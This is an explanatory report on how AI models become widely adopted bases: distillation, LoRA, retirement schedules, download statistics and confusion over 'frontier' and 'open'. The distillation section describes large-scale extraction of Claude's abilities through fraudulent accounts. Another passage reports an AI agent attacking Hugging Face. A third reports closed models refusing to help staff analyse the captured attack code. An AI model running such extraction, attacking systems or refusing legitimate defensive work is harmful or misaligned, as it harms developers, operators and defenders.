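Later in 2025, Alibaba reported better results from on-policy distillation. A student model trained only on its teacher's solutions isn't trained to recover from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers itself, and the loss compares its probabilities with the teacher's at every token. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024 after training on written answers. Reinforcement learning raised that model's score to 67.6% and took 17,920 chip-hours. On-policy distillation, starting from the same model, raised it to 74.4% and took 1,800 chip-hours.

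This method needs the teacher's probabilities, so it works best when the developer owns the teacher model or can download it. For outside developers, an open-weight model is a better teacher in this respect than an equally good closed one.

### The complaints about unauthorised distillation

The leading American companies distil their own models but forbid customers to use the models' outputs to train competing ones. In early 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported that others had broken this rule. Mahmood, a witness at a House hearing, described a February memo in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models' abilities.

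The most detailed complaint was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which blamed three Chinese companies for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and said the companies got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Some prompts had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others had it grade answers for another model's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

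How much this helped is much less clear. Anthropic wrote that the companies' progress depended "in significant part" on American models. Toner thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling, but that the size of the benefit was unclear. Toner also doubted that distillation was the main reason they could follow American companies so quickly. The number of exchanges doesn't show how large the benefit was. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are far fewer than the examples in its own experiment with R1, but distillation can succeed with a small fraction of that number.

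Distillation also cannot copy a whole model. Toner explained that it lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of its own training, but the developer still needs a good base model to start from. Someone who stole a model's weights would not need to do that training or have a separate base model.

The US government has sided with the companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House accused mostly China-based groups of large-scale distillation in a memo on 23 April 2026. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency followed with a joint advisory in September. The advisory named six companies, which Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) lists as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

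China rejected the advisory the next day. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technology. The commerce ministry said distillation was a neutral technique that American companies also used, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Beijing had already made a similar accusation against American companies in July (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

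The commerce ministry is right that distillation is common, as Anthropic and Toner both say. But the American complaint is about distilling a model without its owner's permission. Google is free to distil its own model, Gemini, whereas a competitor that opens thousands of false accounts to distil Claude has broken its contract. It is less clear whether the competitor has also broken the law. Toner said only that recreating a rival's training data "could potentially" count as improperly acquiring trade secrets.

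The US government has so far done little beyond making the accusation. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October it had not put any company on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, for distillation. A week later, Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on a proposal that would have the federal standards agency advise companies on how to stop distillation.

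The companies themselves have gone further, sometimes in ways that hurt their customers. WinBuzzer reports that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden safeguards that altered its answers when the company suspected distillation. Researchers objected that this could distort their tests of the model without their knowing. Anthropic apologised, and now visibly passes such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company has also limited how customers of its newest models can edit earlier parts of a conversation, so some legitimate developers have to change their software. Toner had warned in April that measures against distillation would probably flag ordinary users as well.

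### How others adapt a model

Most people who build on a model never train it. They write prompts, connect the model to their own documents and software, and check the results. If this isn't enough, they can fine-tune the model. The cheapest common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), from Hu and colleagues' *LoRA* (2021).

Much of a model's knowledge is in large grids of weights called matrices. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns has

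8,192 × 8,192 = 67,108,864 weights.

Ordinary fine-tuning may change all of them. LoRA leaves the original matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + B × A,

where B has 8,192 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 8,192 columns. The number r is the rank. If r = 16, the two thin matrices contain

(8,192 × 16) + (16 × 8,192) = 262,144 numbers,

so the developer trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 67 million, or one for every 256 in the original matrix. B starts out as all zeros, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins.

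A matrix like W turns one list of 8,192 numbers into another. The matrix A reduces the list to 16 numbers, and the matrix B expands those into a correction that the model adds to W's usual output. Using only 16 numbers limits the kinds of change the correction can make. This is enough for many tasks, because the model already has most of the skills it needs and only has to use them differently.

LoRA mainly saves memory. In a typical setup, ordinary fine-tuning takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or roughly 1,100 gigabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, because the training software stores several other numbers alongside each weight. With LoRA, the original weights take two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes, and the additions need a few gigabytes more. Both figures leave out the memory for the text being processed.

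The additions, together called an adapter, are also small enough to store and share easily. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 fully fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35,000 gigabytes, while one copy with 100 adapters would take up about 354. One set of weights can therefore serve a hundred customers with different specialities, which makes it much more practical as a common base.

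*LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) found that LoRA matched ordinary fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind when the dataset contained more information than the adapter could hold. An adapter also works only with the weights it was trained on, so someone who moves to a newer base model has to train a new adapter.

Low costs also help people who want to misuse a model. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and another House committee estimated that removing the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

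Adapting a closed model is getting harder, at least at OpenAI. The company stopped accepting new customers for its self-service fine-tuning in May 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Customers can still adapt the models with prompts, but anyone who wants to change the weights will increasingly need a model they can download.

### When products come to depend on it

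A model becomes a common base when many products would stop working properly without it. Speed and low price are a typical reason for choosing one. Airbnb said publicly that it relied on Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", a remark the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) quoted in its April letter to the company. Customers can also come to depend on a model without noticing. Google added BERT to its existing search engine, and by 2021, as Bommasani and colleagues noted, billions of people were using a foundation model whenever they searched.

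Programmers then adapt each product to its model by rewriting prompts until they work, building software that handles answers in a certain format, and learning which mistakes to check for. Little of this work carries over perfectly to a different model, so switching to a slightly better competitor may not be worth the trouble.

It may be hard to find out which open-weight model a product depends on. The two House committees observe that someone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without saying where it came from. They say replacing such a model can take months.

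The same report warns that Chinese models may be cheap to adopt but expensive to rely on. It notes that new licences require some large companies to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The worry is reasonable for future models in a line, but it applies much less to weights a company already has, because a new licence for the next model does not normally change the terms of the last one. The company can keep using its copy, but it might have to look elsewhere for an upgrade.

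Many models never become a base that others build on. Customers may find a new model too slow, too expensive or too unpredictable for everyday use, or their own rules may bar them from using its supplier. A better model can also come out before they finish testing this one.

### How long a closed model remains available

The developer of a closed model decides when everyone has to stop using it. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require it to move faster.

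The next table shows this in practice. The start dates come from the models' technical names and can be a few weeks before the public release.

| Model | Date in its name | End of service | Time in between | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 February 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months | 189 days |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 months | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
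| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | Almost 15 months | 60 days |
| GPT-4o | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 (planned) | 29 months | 92 days |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | Almost 20 months | 183 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 16 months | 183 days |

A business that built on one of these models the day it was released had between 1 and 2.5 years before it had to switch to another. Anthropic has retired its more recent models sooner after release than Opus 3, and with much less notice. OpenAI gave GPT-4o customers only three months' notice, half of what it promises for generally available models, and doesn't explain why in its schedule.

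These dates apply to the companies' own services. Amazon and Google also run Claude models on some of their platforms, where they set the retirement dates themselves.

Anthropic says it retires models to free up capacity for new ones. A model needs chips with its weights loaded even when few people are using it, and Anthropic says the cost of keeping old models available rises roughly in proportion to how many there are. As an early exception, it has kept Opus 3 available after retirement. It has also committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models, and hopes to offer past models again one day. OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated computing capacity so they can keep using an old model after its shutdown date.

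Moving to the recommended replacement can require software changes beyond updating the model's name. Anthropic's newest interface, for example, no longer accepts "temperature", the setting that controls how varied a model's word choice is, so software that relied on it needs a different approach. Both companies advise customers to test the replacement on their own tasks before switching.

A model's retirement is more disruptive for customers who have fine-tuned it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models when it retires the models they came from. A company that fine-tuned GPT-4o will lose its version on 14 January 2027, eight days after OpenAI stops accepting new training jobs. The company can keep its training data, but it never had a copy of the weights.

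Downloaded weights have no such deadline. A hospital that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 in 2024 can run the same model with the same adapter in 2034 if it keeps the files and has suitable hardware. Researchers can also repeat an old experiment on exactly the same model. Anthropic acknowledges that they can't do this with a closed model once the company has retired it.

However, the owner of the copy has to do the maintenance. The model will lack information about events after its training unless someone supplies it, and the hospital must keep the surrounding software secure without the original developer's help. Most users of open-weight models will probably switch to a newer model within a few years, but they can choose when.

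## Which models became common bases, and which did not?

BERT and GPT-3 are old enough to trace from first publication to wide use. People built on BERT's original weights, but most products built on GPT-3's line of models came to depend on its successors.

### BERT and GPT-3

Google researchers published BERT in October 2018 with record scores on 11 language tasks, and put the weights online within weeks under the Apache 2.0 licence. Pretraining the larger version had taken four days on 64 specialised chips, but outsiders could fine-tune it for a new task in a few hours on one graphics card. In early 2020, *A Primer in BERTology*, by Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, reviewed more than 150 studies of BERT.

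Google started using BERT in its search engine in October 2019, at first for about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. BERT was better than the old system at interpreting small words that change the meaning of a question. In Google's example, the old system had returned a page for Americans going to Brazil when the search was about whether a Brazilian travelling to the United States needed a visa. A year later, Google said it used BERT for almost every search in English.

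OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020 and let selected developers use it through an API from June. By March 2021, the company counted more than 300 applications that used the model. Other developers had to join a waiting list until November 2021.

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 further trained to follow instructions, the default in its API. ChatGPT launched that November with a model from the GPT-3.5 series. In March 2023, OpenAI offered ChatGPT's model to developers at $2 per million tokens, whereas the largest GPT-3 model had cost $60 in 2021. By November 2023, two million developers were using its models, and two months later OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models.

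### Llama's early lead and Qwen's rise

Meta offered the first Llama models to approved researchers in February 2023, and copies soon leaked. Llama 2, released that July, allowed most commercial use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face from November 2023. At first, models from the French company Mistral had the most new derivatives, which people make by modifying another model's weights. Mistral's share of new derivatives peaked at 57% in December 2023, mostly because of one model with 7 billion parameters and another that combined several expert subnetworks.

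Llama 3 came out in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July, and by August Meta had 44% of new derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen had 1% in January 2024. Its share grew quickly after the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024, and by February 2026 it had 69% to Meta's 11%. Total downloads changed more slowly because Llama had a head start. Qwen passed Llama in September 2025, with 325 million downloads to 324 million, and by March 2026 it had nearly twice as many.

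Both companies released a new generation in April 2025. Qwen3 came in sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, while the smallest Llama 4 model had 109 billion. Lambert and Brand also looked at OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. Meta's share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. The data covered only each month's ten most popular open models, so some customers may still have been using Llama.

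Many people kept using the older Llama models. By May 2026 they had downloaded the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 about 152 million times, more than any other model of roughly that size.

### DeepSeek and Kimi

DeepSeek became popular with far fewer models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 accounted for as much as 76% of OpenRouter's open-model traffic in June 2025, according to Lambert and Brand. But they are too large for most people to run or fine-tune themselves. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counted about 6,000 DeepSeek derivatives, compared with 27,000 for Llama and more than 113,000 for Qwen.

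The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 reached some of the people who couldn't run the original. By May 2026, the 32-billion-parameter version based on Qwen had 24.7 million downloads, almost the same number as R1 itself. Those downloads are a sign of interest in DeepSeek's reasoning, but they also make Qwen a more common base.

Moonshot AI's Kimi models are larger still, and their popularity is more recent. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, had 11.7 million downloads by late May. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July, they received more than 4,000 likes on Hugging Face in half an hour, according to *月之暗面全栈开源Kimi K3，引爆全球开发者社区* (李, 2026). The cloud companies Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks had their systems ready for the model the same day, and Huawei adapted it to its own chips. Kimi seems to be spreading as DeepSeek did, with most customers using a very large model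 through a company that hosts it.

### The latest counts

The newest download shares come from *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an article in The Stochastic Parrot, a news site written by AI models. It credits each download to the developer of the original base model, so a compressed copy of a Qwen model counts for Qwen no matter who uploaded it. Qwen had 51% of the language-model downloads it tracked on Hugging Face in September 2026, up from 29% a year earlier and 7% in July 2024. Meta had 4.6%. Its monthly downloads had fallen only from 50.7 million to 40.8 million, but total downloads had grown 2.8-fold. That works out to roughly 890 million downloads in September 2026, about 450 million of them for Qwen.

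Counting downloads by original developer rather than by uploader makes a large difference for some companies. Copies uploaded by others accounted for 70% of Mistral's downloads and 38% of Qwen's, but only 8% of OpenAI's.

In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives. The summer report had 151,448, which Constellation Research quotes as 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models. Google's total was in between, at 82,506. By the end of November there were more than 170,000 Qwen derivatives, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the autumn report. The summer report gave a growth rate of 180 to 210 new derivatives a day, which seems to have stayed about the same since.

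In August, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Alibaba's own total was much higher, at more than 300,000 derivatives. The difference may come from how a derivative is defined, since Hugging Face's spring total rises to more than 200,000 if it includes every model whose page tags Qwen.

Rokid, which makes smart glasses, hosts a fine-tuned version of Qwen for its users, according to *So Long, GPT-5. Hello, Qwen*. The glasses can identify products in front of the camera or draft messages. Airbnb has also said it relies on Qwen, and Singapore's SEA-LION v4 benefits from Qwen's training in 119 languages. The screen maker BOE told People's Daily that it had built a model for its factories on a Chinese open model, which it did not name. BOE uses its own model in product design, manufacturing and quality control.

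Other AI developers build on these models too. The American start-up Thinking Machines launched its fine-tuning service, Tinker, with only open-weight models. 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of the summer report, says that most American open releases above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models. But many of these were only compressed or converted for particular chips. AMD uploaded many such conversions without releasing an original model of that size.

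Research papers offer evidence that doesn't depend on download counts. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among papers on language models that used a single model family, 22.0% used Qwen, 8.6% Llama and 3.0% DeepSeek. Papers that compared several families used Qwen even more often, but according to the study, including a model in a comparison doesn't make it the main research tool.

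### What the counts miss

Hugging Face's download counts do not measure how many people use a model. They count requests for a model's files, so software that fetches a model every time it runs an automatic test can add thousands of downloads without anyone using the model for real work. Small models are especially suitable for such tests. The counts can also understate use, since a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 50,000 employees may count only once. They also leave out downloads from the copies that cloud companies keep and from other sites, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, which many people in China use.

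Different counting methods can give very different download totals. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) found more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone, but Lambert and Brand counted only 476 million for all Llama models from November 2023 to March 2026. They removed unexplained spikes from their older data, which may account for part of the gap. China's industry ministry puts downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion, while Lambert and Brand counted 1.15 billion by March 2026. The ministry's figure may cover more websites and more kinds of model.

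Derivative counts have a similar problem, because they can include copies that nobody has trained further. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the summer report, lists 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF by August. GGUF is a file format for running compressed models on ordinary computers. If all these conversions counted as derivatives, they made up almost a fifth of Qwen's total. They make a model easier to use, but they are not new models in the way that a fine-tuned medical assistant is. Lambert and Brand left them out, along with models that had five downloads or fewer, and still found Qwen far ahead.

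The number of likes a model gets on the site is a poor guide to how much it is used. In the summer report, only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded.

Comparing models of different sizes is also difficult. Lambert and Brand therefore divide a model's downloads by those of a successful model of similar size at the same age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) ÷ C₁₀(b, t).

The relative adoption metric (RAM) divides D(m, t), the number of downloads of model m in its first t days, by C₁₀(b, t), the number for the tenth most downloaded model in size group b at the same age. For example, Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days, compared with 500,000 for the tenth-placed model in its group at that age, so its score was 4.8. Kimi K2.5 scored 9.6 after 90 days, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20 after 180. Very large models look much more successful by this measure than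 by raw download totals, but it can't remove automated downloads or reveal private copies.

None of these figures cover closed models, because their developers don't publish comparable lists of the products that depend on them. Qwen's share of downloads is therefore not its share of the whole AI market. 龙 reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that open models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform for web applications, in June 2026. Closed models presumably handled most of the rest.

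### Small models that never led

The most downloaded model in the summer report was all-MiniLM-L6-v2, with 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. It has about 23 million parameters and turns a sentence into a list of 384 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It can't hold a conversation, but a company can use it to find a customer's question in its help pages even if the wording is different.

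This model was never close to the frontier, and it does one fairly narrow job, so it may not be a foundation model either. But many products need that job done cheaply millions of times a day. It also rarely needs replacing, because a better chatbot doesn't make its lists of numbers less useful. None of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026. Thirteen are dated 2022, the earliest year Hugging Face records, so some may be older.

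More general models have also become popular without leading. By May 2026, gpt-oss-20b had 68 million downloads, more than any other model with between 10 and 50 billion parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it was so good at hacking. They could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public.

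Fable 5 gave anyone who could pay access to most of this class's general ability, except during the brief shutdown in June. 凤凰网科技 reports that it solved 70% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, compared with 74% for the best model at the time. Fable 5's list price was $50 per million output tokens.

Mythos Preview never went on general sale, and neither did unrestricted use of its hacking skills. Fable 5's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, so Mozilla says that its benchmark scores are for the service with these fallbacks included. A company checking its own software for flaws may therefore get less help from Fable 5 than the Glasswing organisations got from Mythos Preview.

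Safeguards on closed models can hinder defenders. After an AI agent attacked Hugging Face, its staff asked leading closed models to analyse the captured code, but the safeguards blocked the work. The staff finished the analysis with a compressed copy of GLM-5.2 on their own machines, according to The AI Wire.

It is too early to say whether Fable 5 became a common base. Customers could build on it from June, but Anthropic had replaced it with Fable 5.2 by November, and no public count exists of the products that used either. Some of the work may already have gone to open-weight models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of DeepSWE tasks, and GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task, compared with $13.41 for Fable 5.

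### GPT-4.5 and Llama 4 Behemoth

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview on 27 February 2025 and called it its largest and best model for chat. Developers paid $75 per million tokens of input and $150 per million of output, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. On 14 April, OpenAI told developers it would remove the model from the API in three months. It recommended they use GPT-4.1, which cost $2 and $8. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important tasks. Some ChatGPT subscribers could still use GPT-4.5 after developers lost access on 14 July.

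Developers therefore had less than five months to build on GPT-4.5, and for more than half of that time they knew OpenAI would withdraw it. Its high price probably put many of them off. The model was also slow, and OpenAI's reasoning models were already much better at mathematics, so it is doubtful whether GPT-4.5 was at the frontier in every respect.

Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth on 5 April 2025, together with two smaller Llama 4 models that people could download immediately. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, and Meta said it beat several leading models on science and mathematics tests although its training wasn't finished. In March 2026 it was still in training and not publicly available, according to *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026). It seems not to have been released by the end of July either, because 腾讯科技's list of that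 year's largest American open models doesn't include it.

Meta did use Behemoth as a base internally, as a teacher for the smaller Llama 4 Maverick. Meta has since returned to smaller open models. Its Muse-Glimmer-30B, released in autumn 2026 under the Apache licence, had 1.25 million downloads by the end of November.

### What made the difference?

The table compares the main cases. Prices are for a million tokens of output.

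| Model | Who could use it | Price or licence | Sizes | A common base? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Anyone, within weeks | Apache 2.0 | Small | Yes, with its original weights |
| GPT-3 | Selected developers for 17 months, then most others | $60 in 2021 | Several | Yes, mainly through its successors |
| Llama 2 and 3 | Anyone who accepted the terms | Meta's own licence | 1 to 405 billion | Yes |
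| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | Anyone | Mostly Apache 2.0 | 0.5 to 235 billion | Yes, the most widely used |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anyone | MIT | 671 billion, plus smaller distilled models | Yes, often through hosting companies |
| Kimi K2.5 and K3 | Anyone | Modified MIT | About 1 and 2.8 trillion | Increasingly, through hosting companies |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations | Restricted service | One | No |
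| Claude Fable 5 | Most paying customers | $50 | One | Too early to tell |
| GPT-4.5 | Paying developers, for under five months | $150 | One | No |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta only | Never released | One | Only inside Meta |

A model can't become a common base unless people have access to it, but access is far from enough. Of the nearly 3 million public models on Hugging Face in the summer, 85.6% had been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

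Among services, there is a good case that a lower price helps a model become a common base. GPT-3's line grew as its price fell, and OpenAI dropped GPT-4.5 in favour of a much cheaper model. 龙 cites a report by the bank UBS about "model routing", in which a company sends difficult work to an expensive model and simple work to a cheap one. This saves money only if the cheap model can do the work. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, so a laboratory might have good reason to pay more.

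The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* argues that Chinese models win largely on price. Any company with servers can host them, and competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. Low prices help explain why customers choose open-weight models over closed ones, but not why they prefer Qwen to Llama, since both are free to download and models of the same size cost about the same to run.

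The effect of size is easier to isolate, because Alibaba released all the Qwen2.5 models below at the same time. The table gives Lambert and Brand's download totals, as of 23 May 2026, for the versions trained to follow instructions.

| Parameters | Licence | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Apache 2.0 | 42.9 million |
| 1.5 billion | Apache 2.0 | 175.0 million |
| 3 billion | Research use only | 89.4 million |
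| 7 billion | Apache 2.0 | 133.8 million |
| 14 billion | Apache 2.0 | 37.6 million |
| 32 billion | Apache 2.0 | 22.2 million |
| 72 billion | Alibaba's own licence | 6.7 million |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model has nearly eight times as many downloads as the 32-billion one. Automated tests probably explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. The 0.5-billion model had fewer downloads than the next two sizes up, so being small isn't enough if a slightly bigger model is much more useful and still needs little computing power.

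The 3-billion model has fewer downloads than the models on either side of it in size, possibly because its licence forbids commercial use. Still, 89 million downloads is a lot for a model that businesses can't legally put in a product. Llama also led for more than a year under a restrictive licence. Permissive terms probably help, particularly with large companies where lawyers review licences, but they don't seem essential.

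Timing could also matter. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model usually peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average, which favours developers who release often. Alibaba released often, while Meta released few models after Llama 4. Being the best open model at the right moment may also help. Chinese developers took the lead in capability in December 2024 and in total downloads about eight months later. Lambert and Brand think even a small lead in performance can bring a large one in use, since people tend to pick the best open model by default.

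It is much harder to say which of these advantages made Qwen successful, because it had nearly all of them. Google's Gemma models also come in small sizes from a large company that updates them, but they had only about 10% of new derivatives for much of 2025 and early 2026. Google's more restrictive licence may have held them back, or developers may have found Qwen better, and download counts aren't enough to tell which.

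## Why do people use the terms inconsistently?

People use "foundation", "frontier" and "open" for different purposes, and nobody has the authority to define them. Even a small model can be given labels that don't fit it. In March 2026, Mistral released Voxtral TTS, a 4-billion-parameter model that reads text aloud. Mistral's Hugging Face page for the model, *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, calls it "a frontier, open-weights text-to-speech model". SiliconANGLE's *Mistral releases an open-weights ‘speaking’ AI model with Voxtral TTS* (2026) said that open weights "means that it's an open-source model".

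By the usual definitions, only the label "open-weight" fits this speech model, which runs on a laptop. Most definitions of "frontier" exclude it because they cover only general-purpose models, and it does one job. It isn't open source either, because its licence forbids commercial use. Someone who saw only the labels might wrongly expect one of the world's most capable models, free for any business to use.

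### The same words with different criteria

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compares the criteria in seven influential papers and policies. Three are less well known: a 2023 text by Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a 2024 proposal by Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues, and a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, which the governor vetoed. A dash means the comparison lists no such criterion.

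| Document | Term | Self-supervised training | Large dataset | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford study (2021) | Foundation | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Foundation, frontier | Yes | Yes | Over 10²⁶ | – |
| Alstott (2023) | Frontier | – | – | Over 10²⁶ | – |
| Biden's executive order (2023) | Foundation, dual-use | Yes | Yes | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10 billion |
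| Romney and colleagues (2024) | Frontier, general-purpose | – | – | Over 10²⁶ | – |
| EU AI Act (2024) | General-purpose | Yes | Yes | Over 10²⁵ | Over 1 billion |
| Wiener's bill (2024) | Frontier | – | – | Over 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ | – |

Every document that uses "foundation" mentions the training data, while three of the four that use "frontier" give only an amount of compute. Four documents call for a large dataset, but none gives a minimum size. Gupta and colleagues think this leaves companies room to argue that they are exempt.

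The table simplifies some of the documents. The EU's two numbers belong to different tiers of its rules, and Stanford's definition doesn't strictly require self-supervision.

The differences in compute still mattered. Gupta and colleagues also list compute estimates for nine models, of which only GPT-4 (2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Gemini 1.5 (5.0 × 10²⁵) exceeded the EU's threshold. Neither reached the 10²⁶ in the American executive order. The same model could therefore have been regulated in France but not in the United States.

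### Synonym, subset or opposite?

Writers also disagree about how the terms relate. Smeaton (2024), in *Understanding Foundation Models*, treats "foundation model" and "frontier model" as synonyms. The paper opens with "Foundation Models or Frontier Models (FMs)" and explains that people had recently begun to say "frontier" because the more advanced models are at the limit of current performance. Smeaton then uses "FM" for both throughout, in a discussion that includes Mistral-7B, a model small enough to run on a laptop.

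In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, a set of voluntary guidelines for developers, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) define frontier models as the "largest-scale, highest-capability subset" of foundation models. They add that this subset roughly matches both the "dual-use" models in Biden's executive order and the EU's models with systemic risk. The match is inexact because one of their four examples, Llama 3.1 405B, is above the EU's threshold but below the American one.

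Nvidia's glossary page *What Are Frontier Models?* defines them as "today's most advanced general-purpose AI models", a definition that doesn't mention access. But Nvidia then comes close to treating "frontier" as the opposite of "open". It advises customers to keep private data on "locally-hosted open models" and use frontier models for general tasks, which makes sense only if someone else runs the frontier models. Nvidia also describes Alpamayo, its line of models for self-driving cars, as frontier models, and later lists Alpamayo 1 as an example of open technology. It therefore treats Alpamayo as both frontier and open, though the models aren't obviously general-purpose, as its definition requires.

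The glossary also refers to "open source models" such as Nvidia's Nemotron, but Nvidia's *What Are Open Models?* recommends "open weights" and "open models" as more precise terms.

American officials have not settled what counts as a frontier model. The White House's August 2026 plan for vetting frontier models exempted open ones, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A week earlier, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) had listed "what counts as a frontier model" among the remaining questions. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) avoids the problem by writing about two frontiers, one for open models and one for closed models. Mistral similarly describes its Mistral Large 4 as "advancing the frontier of open models".

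### Where the confusion comes from

When Nvidia contrasts frontier models with open ones, it confuses how a model ranks with who can download it. A model can be both frontier and open, as Barrett and colleagues thought Llama 3.1 405B was in August 2024. Nvidia's *The Future of AI Is Open and Proprietary* reports that the company held a session on "open frontier models" at its own conference. The contrast survives because the very best models tend to be closed, so a customer who takes "frontier" to mean "closed" will usually be right. Smeaton's use of "frontier" and "foundation" as synonyms probably has a similar explanation, since many of the foundation models that people discussed in 2024 were also among the most capable.

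Lists of frontier models also go out of date, but the documents containing them stay online. Barrett and colleagues sensibly dated their list, which in August 2024 included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. By late 2026, OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-4o was one of its cheapest models.

Some claims go out of date much faster. On 6 October 2026, Mistral said that Mistral Large 4 significantly outperformed any open-weight model from the United States or Europe. By 17 October, according to Lambert, Meta had released the weights of a better model, and Mistral had not yet released Mistral Large 4's.

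Companies often apply the label "frontier" to a whole product line rather than a single model. Mistral (2025) described its Mistral 3 family, with models from 3 billion to 675 billion parameters, as "built for frontier intelligence". It advertised the 8-billion-parameter version as "frontier AI to the edge", meaning for laptops and other local devices. Even the largest model in the family first ranked sixth among open models on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers.

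Journalists also apply the label to companies. Masnick (2026) called Anthropic, OpenAI and Google "the three leading frontier model labs". This is a reasonable description of the companies, but it could lead readers to think that every model they make is a frontier model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, for example, was never a frontier model.

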